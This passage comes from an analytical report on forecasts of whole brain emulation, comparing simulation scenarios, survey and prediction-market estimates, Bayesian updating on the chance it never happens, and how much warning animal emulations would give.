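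RAND mistakenly credits the 2008 roadmap, which makes the omission harder to catch because a reader who checks the roadmap will not find the simulation or its failed runs. Language models drafted most of the RAND report and human researchers checked the facts, but Mandelbaum had already made the same omission in 2022 without that method.

Conditional forecasts are useful as long as the condition is reported with the forecast. RAND recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different levels of investment.

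### Comparing and mixing the scenarios

The next table compares the three scenarios in the same years and adds an equal-weight mixture, the average of the three chances. Sandberg published only a few points on each curve, so most of the entries are rough interpolations.

| Emulation arrives by | Koh–Magee | Nordhaus | Exponential | Equal-weight mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15% | 15% | under 1% | 10% |
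| 2064 | 40% | 29% | 1% | 23% |
| 2080 | 60% | 40% | 5% | 35% |
| 2100 | 72% | 46% | 24% | 47% |
| 2115 | 75% | 47% | 50% | 57% |
| Ever | 80% | 49% | 100% | 76% |

Which scenario is most favourable to emulation depends on the date. The Nordhaus scenario is slightly more favourable than the others until about 2050, and Koh–Magee is the most favourable from then until about 2130. After that the exponential is, although it gives emulation almost no chance before 2064. A government planning for 2070 would therefore see the exponential as the pessimistic scenario, while a philosopher who cares only whether emulation ever happens would see it as the optimistic one.

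The mixture gives a 24% chance that whole brain emulation never arrives and a 50% chance that it arrives by about 2105. Averaging the three published medians would give 2079, which is far too early because the average ignores the runs in which emulation never arrives. The mixture gives only a 35% chance of arrival by 2080.

A mean of forecast dates can't include an answer of "never", but a median can count it as later than every date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that asked AI experts for the year by which they were 90% confident that human-level machine intelligence would exist. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box for "never". The median answer was 2075, but a few very late answers pulled the mean up to 2183.

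The equal weights in the mixture are a judgement, and the result depends on them. Dropping the exponential scenario from the mixture raises the chance of arrival by 2064 from 23% to 34%, but it also raises the chance of "never" from 24% to 36%.

Equal weights in particular are open to doubt. The two sigmoid scenarios rely partly on data from the same machines, so giving each of them a third counts some of the evidence twice. The exponential scenario assumes a constant growth rate, which the historical record contradicts. All three scenarios also assume that budgets never grow, which no choice of weights can correct.

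### What waiting teaches

If emulation has not arrived by some late date, the chance that it never will should go up. Out of 100 runs on the Koh–Magee data, 60 succeed by 2080, 20 succeed later and 20 never do. Somebody in 2080 who sees no emulation can rule out the first 60. Half of the remaining 40 never succeed, so the chance of "never" has risen from 20% to 50%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the original chance of "never" and F(t) is the conditional chance of arrival by year t, then

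chance of "never", given no arrival by t = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − F(t)))

For 2080 this is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.50.

| No emulation by | Chance of "never", Koh–Magee |
|---|---|
| 2040 | 20% |
| 2053 | 25% |
| 2064 | 33% |
| 2080 | 50% |
| 2100 | about 70% |

The last row uses Sandberg's remark that there is a tail of about 10% for success after this century, which we take to mean a tenth of the successful runs.

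The lack of an emulation in 2026 is almost no evidence that one will never arrive, because the simulation gives emulation hardly any chance of arriving before 2040. If the starting chance of "never" should be about 5% rather than 20%, as a unit error in the simulation would imply, then reaching 2080 without an emulation raises it only to about 17%, assuming the arrival dates are not also moved earlier.

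Somebody who is unsure which scenario is right learns less from waiting. In the equal-weight mixture, reaching 2080 without emulation raises the chance of "never" only from 24% to 36%. A low ceiling would produce a long wait, but so would slow exponential growth, and the weight on the exponential scenario rises from a third to about half.

An observer in 2080 would know much more than that nobody had emulated a brain. If computing were still getting cheaper every year, the delay would be only weak evidence of a ceiling on computing power. If the scan and the model were finished and the price of computing had been flat for 30 years, the chance of "never" would be far above 50%, unless budgets were still growing. The calculation with Bayes' rule averages over such cases.

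### Forecasts by judgement

The simulation derives its dates from separate guesses about hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Other forecasters have estimated the date of emulation directly, and they differ in how they treat "never".

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory (a 12% response rate) and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience (7%). The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how overrepresented emulation enthusiasts were among those who replied.

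The survey asked by which year "there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. Respondents gave the years for which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident, picking from a list that ran from 2025 to 2200 and ended with "Never". For a human, the median answers were 2075, 2125 and 2200.

The survey's list of answers included "Never", so these forecasts are unconditional and later than the Koh–Magee ones. They come closest to the exponential scenario, whose median of 2115 would round to 2125 on the list. But the respondents were weighing every obstacle to emulation and answered no separate question about computing power.

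The median answer for 90% confidence was 2200, so at least half of the respondents saw no more than about a 10% chance of "never". Both sigmoid scenarios give a lower chance of eventual success. The median may overstate the respondents' confidence, since the list had no option between 2200 and "Never", and someone who had 2400 in mind may well have picked 2200. At the other extreme, 10.3% of respondents gave emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

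Another answer in the same survey is harder to reconcile with this optimism. Respondents considered an ideal case in which researchers have a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed electrical recordings of its cells. Their median estimate of the chance that an emulation could then, even in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memory was 62%. The two medians could come from different halves of the sample, but some respondents probably had a looser standard for emulation in mind when they gave dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report comments about the ambiguity of "emulation".

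The 62% also gives a rough idea of what the simulation leaves out by assuming that somebody can always turn a scan into a working model. Treated as the chance that this assumption holds, it lowers the eventual chance of emulation on the Koh–Magee data from 80% to 50%, and the chance by 2064 from 40% to 25%. By this measure, interpreting the scan is a bigger threat to emulation than hardware. (A median of personal guesses about animals is a crude stand-in for that chance.)

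The forecasting platform Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can enter. Its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median of November 2073 from 173 forecasters in October 2025, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Forecasters enter a date, and the question is scheduled to resolve in 2300, so at best it could separate emulation by 2300 from everything later, including "never". People who think emulation is impossible also have little reason to enter a date. The median is therefore probably closer to a forecast conditional on emulation happening, and its near match with the unconditional Koh–Magee median of 2072 means little.

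A prediction market can list "never" as an answer without giving a good estimate of its probability. "Never" stood at 11% in Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded*, but only six people had traded, and the rules count any upload after 2099 as "never".

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, gives a personal estimate in the essay for Asimov Press. It draws on more than 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and conversations with more than 50 researchers. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and calls these figures optimistic. The date could slip by 20 to 50 years, as far as the late 2090s, and the cost could be ten times higher.

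This forecast assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, and it concerns a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of one person. Schons gives no probability for the date or for "never". The budget is still informative because even its low end is at least ten times the maximum in Sandberg's simulation, although this budget has to cover scanning as well as computers.

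| Forecast | Sample | Date for a human brain | Was "never" an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 finished the survey | 2125 (median) | Yes |
| Metaculus | 173 self-selected forecasters | November 2073 (median) | No, only dates |
| Asimov Press | One researcher | Late 2040s, plus 20 to 50 years | No |

The only forecast that included "never" as an option also has the latest date, which is consistent with that option making forecasts later. But with three forecasts that differ in so many other ways, this could easily be a coincidence.

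*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on computers that might have experiences of their own, adds that late dates are less certain than they look because a catastrophe could end the research first, and a later expected date leaves more time for one. A 0.1% annual chance of such a catastrophe would give even the exponential scenario some chance of "never", and an emulation due in 2115 would have about an 8.5% chance of being prevented.

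### If advanced AI comes first

The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive before emulation and remove most of the non-physical obstacles. For example, tracing neurons through the scanned images would become almost free, and AI would design better experiments. The remaining laboratory work is slow and has to happen largely in sequence: 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change over time, 2 to 4 to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 to scan a human brain. The post therefore expects emulation several years after AGI rather than several months. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process so much, because it has dozens of steps that depend on one another and on the pace of chemistry. Forecasters are more doubtful still. In December 2024,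 49 of them put the chance at 1.5% on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* They do agree that other AI will probably come first, giving emulation a 1% chance of reaching human-level digital intelligence before it in Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016). In the simulation, faster scanning and neuroscience would make hardware the last technology to arrive more often, but would leave the chance of "never" unchanged. That chance would fall only if AI also found ways to simulate neurons with less computing power, designed a successor to conventional chips or made the world much richer. All three seem plausible, though none would remove the physical limits that make level 10 so hard.

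### How much warning there would be

If hardware is the last technology to arrive, emulations of smaller animals, which need less computing power, give warning of a human one. Neuron counts allow a rough estimate of how much. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so if the computing power required grows in proportion to neurons, a project can afford to emulate a mouse about ten doublings of price-performance before it can afford to emulate a human. At 1.7 to 2.5 years per doubling, that is 17 to 26 years of warning. An emulation of a fruit fly, which has 140,000 neurons, would come 33 to 48 years before a human one.

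These are upper estimates at those growth rates. If the methods became ready only five years before the hardware, the mouse and human emulations would be at most five years apart. Slower growth would lengthen the warning time. The survey's median dates for a mouse and a human, 2065 and 2125, are 60 years apart. If computing power were the only difference, that gap would correspond to one doubling every six years.

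A working mouse emulation would not prove that a human one was coming. At the median Nordhaus ceiling, the hardware for a human brain at level 6 would cost $16 billion, while the hardware for a mouse brain would cost about $13 million. Laboratories could emulate mice for centuries without anyone paying for a human emulation. In its early years, such a future would differ from one where human emulation eventually succeeds only in the price of computing and the size of budgets.

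There is less warning if either of the other two bottlenecks, neuroscience or scanning, is the last to be solved. If neuroscience is last, computers are already powerful enough, and human emulation could soon follow mouse emulation. If scanning is last, Sandberg expects that people may run many copies of the few brains scanned by then. Sandberg also thinks adapting to emulation could take a global effort lasting decades, so a short warning might not be enough.

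So far, there are no signs that a lack of computing power will hold back brain emulation. According to Asimov Press, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm *C. elegans* has only about 300. If computing power were the only obstacle, a good worm emulation would have existed for decades. The field lacks data. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons, and only while it is held still. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain the size of a fruit fly's could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million.

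The first accurate animal emulations would also show how much detail is needed to emulate those brains. That would narrow the range of estimates for the chance of "never", perhaps decades before anyone tried to buy a computer to emulate a human brain.
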